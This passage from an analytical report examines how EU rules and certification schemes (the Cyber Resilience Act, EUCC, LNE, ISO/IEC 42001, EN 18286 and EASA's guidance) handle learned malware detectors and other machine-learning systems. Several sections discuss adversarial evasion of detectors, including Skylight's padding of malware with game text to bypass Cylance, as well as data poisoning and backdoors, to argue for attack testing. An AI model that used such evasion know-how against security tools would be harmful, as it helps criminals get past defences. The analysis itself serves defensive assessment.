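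In *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, Poireault (2026) reports that ETSI released final drafts of standards for 17 product categories in August, including antivirus software, firewalls and systems for analysing security logs. The comment periods ended between mid-September and mid-November, and ETSI expected to finish the standards by December.

Several of the drafts require modern cryptography, secure default settings, a machine-readable list of software components and a way to install updates after sale. These features protect the detector as a piece of software, but a detector with all of them could still miss padded malware. If the final antivirus standard goes no further, a company could follow it and assess its own product without measuring how easily attackers can evade the model.

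### What the maker owes after the sale

The maker must support the product for as long as customers are likely to use it, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. During this period, the maker must fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide free security updates and test the product regularly. Orrick notes that the maker must also check whether new threats call for new tests, not just repeat the old ones. The guidance isn't binding, but it is good advice for a malware detector, since criminals keep finding new ways to disguise malware.

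The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Skylight's technique of adding text from a game to malware seems to exploit a weakness of this kind. The Act also requires makers to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Researchers can nearly always find a disguised file that gets past a learned detector, so a literal reading of this requirement might keep every such detector off the market.

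The July guidance accepts that makers can't remove all risk, but they must reduce it enough to meet the legal requirements. They can't use their own risk tolerance or costs to decide what is enough. This is stricter than EN 304 223, which lets operators take both into account. A sensible reading is that the maker must fix a weakness to a specific known evasion trick before sale and cover the general danger of evasion in its risk assessment.

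Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Good-faith discoveries by researchers don't trigger this duty, so the maker would have had to report the trick Skylight found only if there was reliable evidence that criminals were using it.

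It isn't clear what counts as exploiting a weakness in a model. Every detector misses some new malware that it has not yet learned to recognise. If the detector's maker reported every missed file, authorities would receive too many reports to be useful, but if it reported none, they might not learn that criminals had found a reliable way past the product.

The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. They apply to a product already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it later. According to Orrick, even such a modification doesn't oblige the maker to bring the entire older product into compliance. The reporting duties, however, already apply to older products.

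### When an update becomes a new product

A substantial modification is a change after the first sale that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. The modified product counts as new and needs another conformity assessment, though the maker doesn't have to repeat tests of unaffected parts.

Recital 39 applies this to software. An update that raises the level of cybersecurity risk is a substantial modification, but a security update that lowers the risk without changing the product's purpose is not. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the final guidance allows for cases in which even a security update is substantial.

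Under the AI Act, changes to a learning system explicitly don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and assessed them in advance. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of substantial modification has no such exemption. Its Recital 38 describes substantial modifications as changes that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, so describing daily learning in that assessment should help the maker argue that it isn't one. But recitals aren't binding, and a planned change that breaks a security requirement would still seem to meet the definition.

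A product keeps its original legal date after an update that isn't substantial. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) gives the example of a program first sold on 1 January 2028. A slightly updated version bought later that month still legally dates from 1 January. A malware detector first sold on the same date and given a new model every day could have had 731 updates by 1 January 2030 and still legally date from 2028, provided none of the updates was substantial.

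### The daily detector under the Cyber Resilience Act

Suppose a company trains a new model for its malware detector in its laboratory every night and sends it to customers each morning. The detector keeps the same purpose, and on most days the new model recognises more malware than the last. The company can reasonably treat these updates as not substantial and rely on its original assessment, as long as it keeps its risk assessment and technical documentation up to date.

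Other days are harder to classify. In the earlier example, retraining improved detection of ordinary malware but let through more malware that had been altered. Even if the retrained model misses fewer malicious files in total, a bank targeted by skilled attackers may face more risk than before. The regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability of an incident and the size of the loss, but it leaves the maker to decide whose losses to count and how.

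Small daily changes add up, so the company should compare each new model with the version it originally assessed, rather than with the previous day's. This is probably also the better legal reading, because that is the version the assessment covered.

The choice of outside assessment makes a large difference for a product that changes daily. After a type examination, the maker must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and the body must approve it as an addition to the certificate. A cautious company might send a notice for every daily update, or 365 a year. Under full quality assurance, the notified body could instead approve a release procedure, such as testing every model on newly altered files and holding back those that miss too many. The procedure would need a demanding test, because checking only for a corrupted model file would not show how many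 altered files the model misses.

An advantage of type examination for detectors is that the notified body must follow changes in the state of the art and decide whether the approved product needs further investigation. A new method of disguising malware could therefore prompt a review even if the maker had changed nothing. However, the notified body can generally publish its evaluation report only with the maker's consent, so customers may not learn what it tested.

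The requirement that manufacturers keep each security update available for at least ten years makes little sense for malware-detection models released daily. If every model counts as a security update, a manufacturer would have to keep about 3,650 models after ten years. An old device may still need an old code patch, but hardly anyone needs a ten-year-old model when a newer one works on the same device. Independent testers could, however, use the archive to measure how the detector had changed.

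A detector that learns on the customer's own computer fits these rules even less well, because Recital 39 covers updated versions that the maker puts on the market, and each copy of this detector changes after delivery. The maker must still correct a product that it has reason to believe no longer complies, but it can't test a model before use if that model is created on the customer's network.

### What an EUCC certificate covers

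The Cybersecurity Act sets three assurance levels: basic, substantial and high. The European Commission adopted the EUCC scheme, which offers the upper two, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Certification under the scheme is voluntary unless another law or a contract requires it.

An evaluation starts with a document called the security target, in which the maker lists the threats and the protections it claims the product provides. The target of evaluation is the part of the product that the laboratory examines. The evaluated configuration is the exact version and settings to which the result applies. If the laboratory examined a detector with automatic learning turned off, a bank that turns learning on is no longer using the evaluated configuration.

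The assurance level depends partly on how hard the laboratory tries to break the product. According to a recital reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, EUCC uses the five components of the Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The substantial level corresponds to components 1 and 2, and the high level to components 3 to 5. The higher components assume more capable attackers.

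Evaluators rate an attack on ordinary software by adding up points for the resources it takes. The table applies this general method to Skylight's bypass of Cylance, with ratings estimated from the published accounts.

| Factor | Skylight's attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a week | 1 |
| Skill | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Available to any customer | 0 |
| Access | Bought a copy | 0 |
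| Equipment | Ordinary computers | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

A total of 9 or less means an attacker with only "basic" potential could succeed, and a product with such a weakness should fail even at the substantial level. This kind of scoring would be a useful addition to the attack success rates AI researchers usually report.

But Skylight's attack would count only if the maker claimed in the security target that the detector could recognise disguised malware. The maker could instead claim that only administrators can change the settings, that nobody can secretly alter the logs and that the product accepts only genuine updates. The laboratory could confirm these claims without trying any adversarial examples. EUCC therefore allows a test of evasion but doesn't require one.

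### How a patched product keeps its certificate

EUCC certificates normally last at most five years, and a longer period needs approval from a national authority. A detector whose model is updated daily would go through more than 1,800 models in five years. If the certificate covered one exact model, it would apply to the current product for only a day.

The scheme deals with changes under "assurance continuity". The relevant annex, as reproduced by Lexaris, lists four activities: reassessing an unchanged product, evaluating the effects of a change, applying patches under an assessed process, and reviewing how the maker manages the product's lifecycle. The last two are available only if the original certification included them.

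As adopted in 2024, the scheme lets a maker use an assessed patch process in three situations, which suit a learned detector to different degrees:

1. The patch affects functions outside the target of evaluation. The maker reports it to the certification body, and the certificate stays the same. This would work for daily models if the maker kept the model outside the evaluation, but the certificate would then provide no evidence about detection.
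2. The patch makes a minor change that the maker and the laboratory defined in advance. The maker sends it to the laboratory for review. A daily model might qualify if the process set limits on how far its behaviour could change, but the laboratory would have a new model to review every day.
3. The patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects. The maker can release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product. An urgent repair to a model after an attack like Skylight's could qualify, but routine retraining would not.

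*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) has since revised the rules on assurance continuity and on certifying series of products.

A maker that wants the certificate to cover detection would do best to certify a stable version and define narrow limits for later models. Even then, the laboratory would have to automate most of its review. The maker could run a fixed test every night, and the laboratory could design new attacks every few months. The certificate would then depend heavily on the maker's own testing between the laboratory's visits.

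EUCC also requires certificate holders to analyse the effect of a reported vulnerability, inform the certification body and fix the problem where possible. If the product no longer meets the requirements, the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

A certificate can also become outdated when only the threats change. A recital on Europalov explains that a new threat environment could require reassessment of an unchanged product. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. This would suit an unchanged detector that has become easy to evade because attackers have learned new ways to alter files, as in McFadden and colleagues' experiment, but someone has to notice the new threat and start the reassessment.

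### Using these regimes as evidence for the AI Act

For the few security products that are high-risk AI systems, work under either regime can count towards the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the essential security requirements, its maker handles vulnerabilities properly, and the maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The maker still has to prove accuracy and robustness separately.

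The third condition makes this much less of a shortcut than it appears. To demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires, a maker must address poisoning and adversarial examples, and under Recital 51 the risk assessment should cover both. But neither provision specifies an attack, a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate, so the evidence may be no more informative than what the AI Act already requires.

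A product's class can nevertheless lead to a stricter procedure. For example, a water company's intrusion detector may also be able to shut down pumps. If this use makes it high-risk, the AI Act lets the provider assess it through internal control. But if intrusion detection is its core functionality, it is also a class II product, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessment of its cybersecurity. The provider can still assess the rest itself.

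Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act also create a presumption of conformity, but only with the requirements they cover. The same limit applies when a maker uses such a certificate for the Cyber Resilience Act. An EUCC certificate that covers only a detector's login system and update mechanism therefore can't be used to show that its model resists evasion.

In *The risk of unreliable standards*, legal scholar Casarosa (2024) doubts that this system of standards and certificates can make AI trustworthy. Shortly before the AI Act was adopted, Casarosa argued that the Act's cybersecurity requirements lacked detail and that it set no date for revising the Commission's common specifications. On this view, a certificate could rest on standards that were too vague from the start and later became outdated. Casarosa also saw a conflict of roles, because CEN and CENELEC advise on the same requests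 for standards that they then receive.

Article 15, as adopted, covers attacks during deployment as well as attacks on training. It names adversarial examples, which attackers use against a finished model, and attacks on confidentiality, which can include copying a model by observing its outputs. Casarosa's criticism that the article covers only attacks on training, and misses such copying, therefore goes too far.

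Under the law, a security certificate creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. If it doesn't cover poisoning or evasion, the provider needs other evidence. In practice, this safeguard depends on someone reading the security target and noticing what is missing, which a buyer who sees only the words "EUCC certified" is unlikely to do. A certificate for an AI product should therefore state whether the laboratory attacked the model.

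### ENISA and the revision of the Cybersecurity Act

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, prepares certification schemes for the Commission to adopt. Its early work on AI consisted mainly of studies. In 2020 it published an overview of threats to AI. Casarosa cites this overview for risks ranging from deliberate abuse and eavesdropping to outages and legal problems. In 2023 ENISA concluded that existing security standards could cover many risks of AI if developers had guidance on applying them, but that machine learning also needed its own standards.

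This work does not appear to have led to a European certification scheme for AI, although the CEPS task force had called for ENISA to coordinate assessments throughout a product's life. During the negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted ENISA to deal directly with the new AI Board on emerging security problems. The final law instead made ENISA a permanent member of an advisory forum. Casarosa regretted the change because the Board lost a direct link to the agency that specialises in these threats.

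In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, partly so that new certification schemes would be developed within 12 months by default. EUCC took about four and a half years from the Commission's request to adoption. The 2019 Act remains in force until a revised law takes effect. A faster procedure would make an AI scheme more practical, but the drafters would still have to decide which attacks a laboratory must try and how a certificate can cover later versions of a model.

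## Certificates for the way AI is developed

A certifier can examine how a company develops all of its models rather than examine one model. The certificate can then stay valid after the next update, which is difficult for a product certificate such as EUCC's. LNE, the French national testing laboratory, launched a certification of this kind for AI in 2021. The international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 followed in 2023, and the European quality-management standard EN 18286 in 2026. All three can make a company organise its work on robustness, but none limits how often an attack may succeed.

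### What LNE requires at each stage

LNE spent about a year on its standard, with help from companies that included Orange, Thales, Michelin and the consultancy Axionable, according to the news site ActuIA. The certification is voluntary and covers any function based on machine learning, in any sector. Delaborde (2023), in *AI Processes Certification*, a presentation by the head of LNE's AI evaluation department, explains that it certifies how a company designed a product, not the product itself. The standard covers four processes:

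1. **Design.** The company turns the customer's needs into specifications, agrees acceptance criteria with the customer and analyses the risks. The analysis must allow for false data, including data from cyberattacks.
2. **Development.** It checks the training and test data, looks for overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) and archives its models.
3. **Evaluation.** It tests the system by a documented method and compares the results with the specifications.
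4. **Maintenance.** It keeps the system within those specifications after deployment and controls any further learning.

*State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, a report by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa for a French project on self-driving vehicles, gives the fullest account of the evaluation stage. Companies must test robustness in normal conditions and in degraded ones, which include sensor failures and a "stress test or adversarial attacks". Taken literally, the "or" means that a maker of malware detectors could test its model on randomly damaged files but not on files altered to fool it.

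LNE's standard is nevertheless stricter than EN 304 223 in one respect, because it ties the test to criteria the company agreed beforehand. If a bank and its supplier agree that at most 5% of altered files may get through, the first version and every retrained version must meet that limit. But if they agree only on a detection rate for ordinary malware, the supplier can meet its specifications without knowing how its detector handles altered files.

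### How an audit runs

An applicant first gets a quote and sends in its documents. Auditors then visit, interview staff, look for departures from the standard and write a report. LNE considers whether the applicant's corrections are adequate, and a committee makes the final decision. Follow-up audits take place after 12 and 24 months, and a renewal audit after three years.

Hussain and colleagues rank four ways of checking a requirement by the confidence they provide. A company's own declaration provides none, and a document review provides little, because a company can write documents that nobody uses. An audit provides medium to high confidence, depending on its length and the auditors' skill. Testing by the certifier provides the most. LNE relies on audits for this certificate. (Barbosa works for LNE, but the ranking doesn't flatter the laboratory's own scheme.)

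An auditor usually sees only a sample of the work. If a company releases 12 models a year, skips the attack tests on three of them, and the auditor checks three releases at random, the chance of missing every skipped test is

(9/12) × (8/11) × (7/10) ≈ 38%.

Checking six releases lowers it to 9%. A company could do better by setting its release software to block any model without a passing test result. The auditor could then try to release an untested model and see whether the software stops it.

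### Who holds the certificate, and how they describe it

Axionable, which had helped develop the standard, received the first certificate. Crédit Agricole's DataLab, which builds AI for the whole banking group, obtained one in February 2023. Crédit Agricole's *The Group Datalab* states that the DataLab was the third organisation in France to do so and that all its current and future AI projects meet the certified requirements. The road builder Colas also holds a certificate.

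Customers can easily mistake these certificates for product approvals. On LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, a manager at Colas says that certifying "our Infracare solution" reassured potential customers, but the page also states that the standard sets no requirements for AI functions themselves. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* adds to the confusion by advertising the process certificate as "reliably demonstrating" the levels of performance and robustness that AI products achieve. A process audit can show that a company measured robustness, but customers still need the measurements.

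LNE's scheme provides for a product sheet that covers performance, intended use, limitations and risks. A bank would learn more about a malware detector from this sheet than from the certificate if the sheet also described the attack and gave the share of altered files that got past the detector.

Since 2021, LNE has also begun certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and now offers the two certificates together. It sells tests and security analyses of AI systems as separate services.

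### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop AI and to those that only use it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text. An organisation must define which risks are acceptable, assess its risks, choose controls for them and have management approve whatever risk remains. It compares its choices with a list of controls in an annex and may leave out any control if it can justify doing so.

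The standard addresses robustness through its controls. AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singapore body that publishes a testing framework, maps its robustness checks to the controls for the AI lifecycle, which include verification, deployment and monitoring. NIST similarly links AI testing to the standard's guidance on verification and monitoring. But a security company could decide that evasion is an acceptable risk, record the decision and still conform to the standard.

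The company also decides which of its activities the management system covers. It could certify the part of the business that runs a customer-service chatbot and leave out the team that trains the malware detector. According to the introduction, systems that keep learning need "special consideration", but it specifies no test or limit on change.

The companion standard ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), applies to the certifiers. Each auditor must have at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI. The audit team must understand machine learning and, where applicable, information security. The competence requirements don't include experience in attacking models, so a qualified team might not notice that a company's attack tests are too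 easy.

Two of its rules help buyers directly. A certificate must identify the version of the company's list of chosen controls, so a bank can ask for that list and see what the company left out. It must also state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products.

ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on AI management systems or carrying out preparatory audits for them. On its ISO/IEC 42001 page, LNE offers both certification and help preparing for it, including a practice audit. The offer may predate the 2025 rules, or LNE may decline to certify the companies it helps prepare.

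### EN 18286 and the Official Journal

EN 18286 is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 and, for high-risk systems, more demanding. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of these systems to have a quality-management system. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the Act, and that the standard doesn't let providers simply pick from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. According to Smith, the Commission's AI Office indicated in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't fully aligned with the Act, so the European committee wrote its own standard. ISO/IEC 42001 has since become a European standard, with a Slovenian edition in 2026, but it isn't part of the harmonisation work for the Act.

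The October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, requires a strategy for meeting each of the Act's essential requirements, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each one, the provider can use a harmonised standard, the Commission's common specifications, another standard or its own technical solution. The maker of the water-pressure monitor therefore couldn't simply declare poisoning an acceptable risk, but it could choose its own test for it. The draft's definition of "verification" accepts a review of documents as evidence, so a claim of verification doesn't guarantee that anyone tested the system by attacking it.

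| Question | LNE certification | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company address robustness? | Yes | If its own risk assessment calls for it | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Must it attack the model? | It must run a stress test or attacks | The company decides | Depends on how it chooses to meet Article 15 |
| Who sets the acceptable failure rate? | The company and its customer | The company | The company, unless another standard or specification does |
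| Who checks? | LNE | A certification body | Usually the company itself |

Portail Qualité listed EN 18286 as published in July 2026, but it isn't clear whether the Official Journal has cited it. A catalogue entry from around the close of the approval vote in June marked it "Not Harmonized". The European Parliament's research service counted it as harmonised in October, but that doesn't prove it was cited, because some EU texts, and the draft of EN 18286 itself, use "harmonised" for any standard adopted at the Commission's request. A company should look for the citation before it relies on the standard. Even with a citation, the presumption of conformity would cover Article 17 and not the robustness requirements in Article 15.

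### Why certify a process at all?

A company that retrains its detector every month releases 36 versions in three years, but all of them may go through the same training data checks, tests and approval process. If those steps reliably catch bad versions, evidence about the steps applies to every version, including future ones.

Auditors can also find problems that a product test would probably miss. For example, an auditor can find that anyone in the company could plant a backdoor by adding files to the training data without approval. Delaborde adds the practical reasons that product tests are expensive, differ between sectors and need methods that may not exist yet.

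However, the argument assumes that a process that works today will keep working. If attackers learned new ways to alter files, as in McFadden and colleagues' experiment, a company could pass the same monthly attack test 36 times while its product became easy to evade. The process therefore has to include a search for new attacks, and an auditor has to check that the tests change.

### A company that follows every step

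A security company might agree with a bank that the company's detector will catch at least 95% of new malware. The company checks its data, keeps its developers and testers apart, and documents everything. The detector catches 96%. For the stress test, the testers add random data to 1,000 malicious files, and the detector still catches 980. The company releases it. A month later, criminals add text from a popular game to their malware, as Skylight did to evade Cylance's detector, and 85% of the altered files get through.

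Under LNE's standard, the company has a good case that it did what was required, because it tested robustness and the results met the criteria agreed with its customer. A skilled auditor might object that the risk analysis should have covered deliberate evasion, since the standard requires it to consider cyberattacks. A less skilled auditor might see complete records and approve the company.

ISO/IEC 42001 might not oblige the company to correct the cause. The standard defines a nonconformity as a failure to fulfil a requirement, and nobody explicitly required the detector to catch disguised files. But a critic could argue that the requirement was implied, because the standard counts "generally implied" expectations as requirements and customers surely expect a malware detector to withstand a simple disguise.

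The draft of EN 18286 drops those words and counts only requirements that are stated and obligatory. This matters less for a high-risk system, because Article 15 requires providers to address adversarial examples where appropriate. A provider that ignored them would have a clear gap in its compliance strategy, though poor testing would be harder to catch. The makers of most malware detectors have no legal reason to follow EN 18286.

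### Product tests inside a process audit

Defenders of process certificates can reply that this company's process was at fault because it should have included a serious attack on each version. A certifier could require one. Hussain and colleagues note that a standard can combine methods, with audits for some requirements and tests for others. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows a product certification scheme to include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so that the product certifier needn't repeat the work.

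This is a good reply, but it implies that records alone aren't enough. The certifier still has to decide who designs the attack and what result blocks a release. If the company decides both, its process can look sound even though it measures the wrong thing.

Auditors could use product tests to check a company's development process. LNE already requires companies to archive their models. At each annual visit, an auditor could pick three of the past year's 12 versions and test them with 400 malicious files altered in a way the company hasn't seen. If the company recorded that 3% of altered files got through and the auditor finds 4%, the company's own tests are probably fairly reliable. If the auditor finds 60%, those tests are too easy, however carefully the staff documented them. An old version may fail because the attack is new, so the auditor should also test the current version and see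 how quickly the company can fix it.

Such an audit would cost more than a review of records, and the auditors would need someone who can design attacks. But it would need only a few tests a year instead of a laboratory test for every release.

### Do certified companies build more secure AI?

LNE's clients report mainly commercial benefits. Colas mentions reassured customers, Axionable's president cites competitive advantages, and Crédit Agricole cites preparation for the AI Act. ActuIA also reports that the audit helped Axionable work more efficiently and reduce risks. None of these accounts includes the success rate of attacks before and after certification, and all the companies have an interest in promoting a certificate they paid for.

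Crédit Agricole is a more useful example. DataLab Group's *Responsible and trustworthy AI* (2024) describes the certified team's own research on models that classify documents and extract information from them. The researchers found that such models were easy to attack and that adversarial training was an effective defence. They also showed that an attacker could, with difficulty, perfectly reconstruct some training data from two models of this kind. Crédit Agricole later reported that new research had strengthened its certified method with defences that raise an alert during an attack. The bank evidently kept improving its process after the first audit, but since it had its own researchers working on adversarial attacks, it might have done so without a certificate.

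The same problem would affect a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies. If certified companies' detectors let through 10% of altered files and other companies' detectors let through 25%, the certificate would seem to reduce failures by 15 percentage points. But if the certified companies' detectors already let through only 12% before they applied, the certificate could account for at most two of those points. Certifiers are well placed to collect the missing figures. They could run the same kinds of attack at the first audit and at renewal three years later, add new attacks each time, and publish the combined results without naming the companies.

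## Aviation's approval of machine learning that is frozen before use

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU, limits its machine learning guidance to models that have stopped learning by the time of approval. The evidence therefore describes the same model that pilots will use, whereas a process certificate can stay valid while a company changes its models. EASA's rules are still proposals, and at first it will accept machine learning only in less critical functions. Approving only frozen models could also work for a malware detector, but only if its maker can verify and release new versions quickly.

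### From tracing code to checking data

Under DO-178, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that they can't do this for neural networks, because they can't turn requirements into particular lines of code. A network contains millions of numbers, and nobody can tell which requirement any one of them fulfils.

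EASA set out "learning assurance" in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It means planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and be robust. Most of the checking therefore shifts from the code to the data, the training and the tests.

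Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for individual parts, build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing the parts first and then the whole aircraft. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. In the first V, developers set requirements, collect data, train a model and verify it. In the second, they build the trained model into the aircraft's software and hardware and verify it again. EASA credits the W to its 2020 study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops AI for aircraft.

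### The steps for a runway detector

The study with Daedalean concerned a runway detector, a neural network that finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft. The steps below follow EASA's guidance, but the numbers in them are invented.

**The operating domain.** The company first describes how pilots will use the system and in what conditions. It then writes a more detailed description for the model alone, the operational design domain, listing each relevant parameter and its permitted range. For a runway detector, these might include distance, height, visibility and the position of the sun, as well as image brightness and blur from vibration. The model's ranges can be narrower than the system's. If the aircraft may land in 3 kilometres of visibility but the model needs 5, the system must work without the model when visibility is between 3 and 5 kilometres.

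Experts review this description, but they can't easily tell whether it is complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a new method to a collision-avoidance system and defined its domain in more detail than others had for the same use.

**Data requirements.** The company specifies where the data may come from, how people must label them, how accurate they must be and how to protect them from corruption. The data must also be complete, representative and applicable to the period in which the system will be used. EASA asks for independent training, validation and test sets. A film of one landing contains hundreds of nearly identical images, so splitting them at random among these sets would inflate the test score, as random splitting did with malware families.

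One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. With ten ranges of distance, five of height, five of sideways position, four of sun position, three of visibility, and a wet or dry runway, there are

10 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 6,000 cells.

At 20 images per cell, the company needs 120,000 images. If it adds brightness, contrast and blur, with four ranges each, the number of cells grows 64-fold and the total rises to 7.7 million images. Even then, two images in the same cell may show very different surroundings, and EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background.

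**Training.** The developers document how they prepare the data and train the model. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, the Daedalean study recommended that learning be repeatable and converge on a stable result.

To verify the trained model, the developers test it on the data they held back. They also have to show that it will perform adequately on new images and stay robust in all foreseeable conditions.

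The model that runs in the aircraft may differ from the one the developers trained. A smaller processor might store the model's numbers less precisely, or a faulty conversion program could change its answers. The developers therefore verify the model a second time after implementation, using the same test data. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a chip design for running such models and lists, among the requirements for use in aircraft, proof that conversion preserves a model's meaning.

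In flight, the system must also record data and detect inputs outside its domain, so that the company can monitor performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

### What the runway studies left unproven

The 2020 study mainly produced a method for building up evidence, which includes the W-shaped process and divides verification into data, learning and the finished model. It also proposed a test of whether data is representative, in which a program estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended domain. The program should return a high probability for data from inside the domain and a low one for data from outside. The test doesn't require labeled images, but developers can check that outside data gets a low probability only for the kinds of outside data they have thought to collect.

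A second joint study covered topics the first had left out, including explainability, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*. In 2022, the American regulator, the FAA, also published a report with Daedalean on using a neural network to guide small aircraft to a runway. These were research projects. EASA's concept paper includes the landing system among its use cases, but describes those use cases as only partial applications of the guidance.

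The studies didn't settle how much data is enough. EASA still expects companies to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually extensive expert judgement. A later research project examined methods for measuring representativeness, generalisation and robustness, and EASA (2024) used the project's first findings in the concept paper.

Statistics alone can't fill this gap. Suppose the detector finds the runway in every image from 100 one-minute test landings, recorded at 30 images a second. If the 180,000 images were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 60,000. But images from one landing share the same runway, weather and light, so counting landings is safer. With 100 successes, the company can claim only that the detector fails on fewer than about 3% of similar landings. A pilot or another instrument would have to catch those failures.

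### What EASA leaves out, and why

EASA ranks AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems may also choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees them and can override them at any time. Level 3 systems act under remote monitoring or with no person involved. The 2024 paper covers levels 1 and 2.

EASA also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation uses development assurance levels, with A for parts whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will initially accept nothing above level C for supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and only level D for unsupervised learning, which doesn't, because operating experience is limited and there are no accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. It also bars companies from lowering the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component. It plans to revisit this once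 it has more experience.

The paper excludes systems that learn in operation, but its list of limits doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that each step of the W-shaped process produces evidence about a particular model, and a system that learns during a flight would replace that model without going through the second verification. A company could test each change automatically on board, but it would need a test set that stays representative and a safe way to reject a bad update. That seems possible for small adjustments, though EASA would still have to decide what evidence to accept.

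Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, doesn't have to continue in operation, because a company can train the model in a simulator and freeze it before approval. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and level 3 systems to a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. The announcement doesn't mention learning in operation.

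### The status of the rules and the industry standard

The concept paper isn't binding, though EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, so it may show how a sector can define the Act's "appropriate level" of robustness more precisely.

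The comment period closed in March 2026. In September EASA had still not responded to the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The EASA terms of reference base this work on the 2024 concept paper, so the exclusion of learning in operation probably carries over.

Companies will also need an industry standard that explains how to comply. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American partner, SAE International, are writing one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It uses the W-shaped process and builds on existing standards for aircraft software and hardware. Regulators are expected to accept it as a way to show compliance.

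The standard is late. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) projected a first public version by mid-2025. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its annual report. EUROCAE also plans companion reports, including one on information security, targeted for December 2026, and one on reinforcement learning, targeted for June 2027.

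### Would freezing suit a malware detector?

Freezing a detector's model would make it much easier to assess. A laboratory could test attacks on the same version that customers run, and a bank could use a hash to confirm that nobody had altered its copy. Attackers could still poison the data for the next version, but the maker would have time to check that data and test the new model before release.

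The main difficulty in applying this approach to malware detection is the operating domain. Runways change slowly, and nobody disguises them to evade detection. The maker of a malware detector can list the file types and sizes it supports, but not the programs criminals will write next year. EASA's requirement that data apply to the period of intended use would be the hardest to meet. Frozen detectors lose recall over time, as the Android experiments showed, and attackers can keep using a successful trick until the next release.

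The cost of freezing depends on two delays. Let v be the time from collecting the training data to releasing the model, and r the time between releases. The data are v old on the day of release and v + r old just before the next one, so their average age is v + r/2. If recall starts at R₀ and falls by s percentage points a month, then

average recall = R₀ − s(v + r/2).

The table assumes a starting recall of 95% and a loss of two points a month.

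| Releases | Time from data to release | Average age of data | Average recall | Missed per 10,000 malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 months | 9 months | 77% | 2,300 |
| Monthly | 3 months | 3.5 months | 88% | 1,200 |
| Monthly | 1 week | About 3 weeks | 93.5% | 650 |
| Weekly | 2 days | 5.5 days | 94.6% | 540 |
| Continuous learning, no delay | None | None | 95% | 500 |

Yearly releases would be a bad choice here. Monthly releases avoid most of the loss if verification is quick. Cutting a month from verification helps twice as much as cutting a month from the interval between releases, so a slow certifier could do more harm than a cautious release schedule.

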